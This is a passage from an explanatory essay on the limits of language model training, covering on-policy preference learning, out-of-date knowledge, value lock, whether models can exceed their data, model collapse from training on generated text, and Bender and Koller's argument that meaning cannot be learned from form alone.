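New answers can still bring a large advantage of their own if they also get accurate labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove this in a simplified setting in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. Suppose C measures how poorly the starting model covers the good answers. Ignoring constant factors, getting within an error of ε takes about C/ε² labelled pairs if all the answers come from the starting model, but about C × log(1/ε) if each batch comes from the latest model. When ε is 0.01, these are 10,000 × C and about 4.6 × C. The proof assumes that the labels for every new batch follow people's true preferences. A reward model fitted once to old labels can't provide such labels, so the theorem describes repeated labelling better than ordinary RLHF.

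### Knowledge that goes out of date

Suppose a yeast company changes the size of its packets a month after a model's training text ends. The model will keep recommending one packet per loaf, which will now be the wrong amount. Even a new model can be months out of date. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out about five months after its knowledge cutoff.

Preference training does little about this, even when the model generates new answers every minute. A model can't discover the new packet size by writing more recipes. Labellers could convey it through their choices, but very slowly. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, and identifying a day of the year takes about 8.5 bits. Labellers would therefore need at least nine comparisons to convey one date, and they would have to know the date themselves.

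A model can get new text through later training or in its input. For example, a search tool can supply a product's current packet size without changing the model's weights. The criticism that a model is out of date therefore applies only if it gets no recent text either way. Search still leaves a smaller problem, because the model may answer from its weights when nothing in the question suggests that the facts have changed.

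### Old text and old values

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned of "value lock", in which a model trained on old text keeps reproducing old attitudes. Bender (2023), in *ChatGP-why*, uses the Black Lives Matter movement as an example. The movement led people to write more articles about shootings of Black people, and to document and update past cases. A model trained on text from before the movement would reproduce the earlier, sparser coverage.

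This criticism assumes that the text stays the same or changes more slowly than society does. But its proponents never claimed that retraining was impossible. Bender's slides mention retraining and fine-tuning as remedies that "would require thoughtful curation", and new data need curation too.

In RLHF, the model generates new answers during training, but a reward model fitted to last year's labels scores them by last year's standards. If the developer hires the same labellers again with the same instructions, the new labels will probably reflect the same values. An AI judge with written principles is easier to change because the developer can rewrite a principle without collecting human labels, but the model's values then depend on whoever writes the principles.

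New data can also come from the wrong mix of people. Suppose 80% of an assistant's users bake in grams and rate one answer a month, while the other 20% bake in cups and rate ten. The cup users then supply 71% of the ratings. Collecting ratings daily instead of yearly would keep the data new but wouldn't change that share.

Bender likewise argues that the size of a web text dataset doesn't guarantee its diversity. The slides report that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and that women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of Wikipedia's contributors. Product feedback can be even more selective. Meta's users put a heart on about one message in a thousand, and Cursor can't train on code from customers who turn on Privacy Mode. A developer could give underrepresented groups more weight only if it knows who they are, and no weighting can recover the opinions of people who don't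 use the product.

### Whether a model can exceed its data

The claim that a model can't exceed its data is partly a theorem when read as a claim about information. Under the data processing inequality, processing a dataset can't add information about whatever produced it. Zhang and colleagues apply this to repeated DPO and conclude that if everything a preference model has learned comes from the original labels, its judgments of new answers can't provide any more information about the labellers.

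Yet repeated DPO did better in their experiment, and online training did better in Tang and colleagues'. The theorem limits what a perfect learner could learn from the labels. Real training falls well short of that limit, so a different way of training on the same data can produce a better model.

The same may be true of ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) had models reason before predicting the next sentence of a document. Another model gave a reward of 1 if the prediction matched the meaning of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. The models generated new reasoning each time, though the documents stayed fixed. A version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights improved from 31.3% to 39.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The lower score is from the same model before this stage, so the comparison doesn't show how much ordinary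 extra training on the same documents would have helped.

The inequality also doesn't limit how much a model can work out. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but finding that move can take an enormous amount of calculation. A program that learns by playing itself gets its data from the rules and its own games, and can become stronger than any human player.

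Verifiable rewards have a similar effect on language models. A model that solves a mathematics problem in 1% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and a program can identify a success by comparing each answer with the known one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that solution. The reasoning in the solution may never have appeared in any text, and the check provides evidence that it led to the right answer.

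This works only if the model succeeds occasionally. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip problems where all the attempts were wrong or all were right, because there was nothing to compare. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), an overview of these methods, describes online preference training as reshaping what a model does more than expanding it, since the training depends on what the model already produces. This dependence limits each round of training, but the limit is less strict over many rounds, because a solution that was rare at first can become common enough to build on.

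Recent mathematical results are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. But a correct proof of a new theorem goes beyond what anyone had written down, even if it builds on earlier mathematics. No source attributes these results to preference training, so they are evidence against a general limit on language models but not evidence for RLHF.

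Preference labels can make a model better than its labellers only where people can recognise a better answer than they would write themselves. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that people's approval stops being a guide to quality once they can no longer tell a good answer from a convincing one. Gains in one skill also don't automatically carry over to others. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained their model only on chat prompts, its Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

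The criticism still applies mostly to facts, such as the new size of a yeast packet, which a model can't work out the way it can work out a theorem.

### Training on a model's own output

Critics also expect each generation of models to be worse than the last, because people are publishing more machine-written text and later models will train on it. This criticism assumes that the training data change between generations.

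Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare content disappeared first, and the output of later generations became nonsensical. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits in different colours.

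Chance explains much of the loss. Suppose 1% of recipes give quantities in ounces. A sample of 100 recipes has a 37% chance of containing none of these. A model trained only on such a sample wouldn't learn to give quantities in ounces, and neither would later generations trained on its output.

The model collapse argument assumes that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) instead added each generation's output to the original data, and collapse didn't occur in their experiments with language models, images and molecules. They also proved, for a simple statistical model, that the error after n generations is n times the first generation's if new data replace old. If the data accumulate, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the first generation's, which never exceeds 1.65. Developers keep old text,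 so the accumulating case seems closer to practice, although the share of human writing still shrinks as machine-written text is added.

RLHF and verifiable rewards also train a model on its own output, but they add an outside judgement of that output. An accurate judgement removes errors that plain copying would pass on, but an inaccurate one can quickly make the model go wrong, as happened to several of Kongsilp's simulated shopping agents after a single night of training on failures.

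Keeping the original data doesn't prevent every loss of variety. Even without sampling error, reinforcement learning can narrow the range of a model's answers because a narrower range earns more reward. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the model's uncertainty about its next token fell substantially under every online method, and preventing this by adding a term to the loss function proved difficult.

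### Words without interaction

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system can't learn meaning from form alone. It defines understanding an expression as recovering the speaker's intention.

Their best-known argument is a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk about sunsets and can even reply "Cool idea!" to instructions for a coconut catapult. Then its correspondent writes that a bear is attacking her and asks what to do with only a stick. The octopus has never connected the words with bears or sticks, so it can't help.

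A later version in Bender's slides puts the reader alone in the National Library of Thailand, with unlimited time but no books containing pictures or other languages. The reader could find common sequences of letters, but could connect them with things only by using outside knowledge, for example by recognizing a translation of a familiar book. Bender adds that children don't learn a language from television or radio alone, but need other people who attend to the same things as they do.

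The library argument doesn't depend on a fixed dataset. It assumes that the learner gets only the form of language, which would still be true if the library received new books every morning. Repeated pretraining on text therefore doesn't answer it. Training on images might, since the thought experiment works only if the pictures are removed.

The argument about meaning is harder to apply to preference training. According to the slides, learning meaning requires access to the outside world, so that a learner can guess at intentions and test the guesses. A model in Cursor's loop does something like this when it offers an edit, the programmer keeps or rejects it, and the result changes the weights. A failed test also shows what the code does, which no amount of similar-looking code can guarantee. These signals link expressions to something outside text.

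This link is limited, though, because the model gets only a sentence or a number, while the baker who complains about her loaf can see and smell it. An octopus rewarded for every popular reply would learn which replies people like, but it might still know nothing about bears. Whether many such links would be enough for meaning depends on how much interaction the definition requires, and the training experiments don't settle that.

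The argument is weaker as a prediction about what models can do. Bender and Koller suggested in an appendix that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model, and base models now do this easily. A defender can reply that the right answer doesn't prove understanding, which is consistent with Bender and Koller's definition, but the defender can then no longer use the model's mistakes as evidence.

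### Conversations that never reach the weights

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a model is learning from a conversation because its developer may train on it later. Suppose a user tells an assistant about the new yeast packets, and the assistant gets the next recipe right. Someone else who asks a minute later may still get the old advice, and the developer may never select the first user's conversation for training.

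The mistake can make criticisms of fixed models look answered when they aren't. Sutton objects that a released model doesn't learn from the consequences of its own actions, and that would still be true if a developer replaced the entire dataset before every release. A user who thinks she has corrected the model for everyone may also see no reason to report the error elsewhere.
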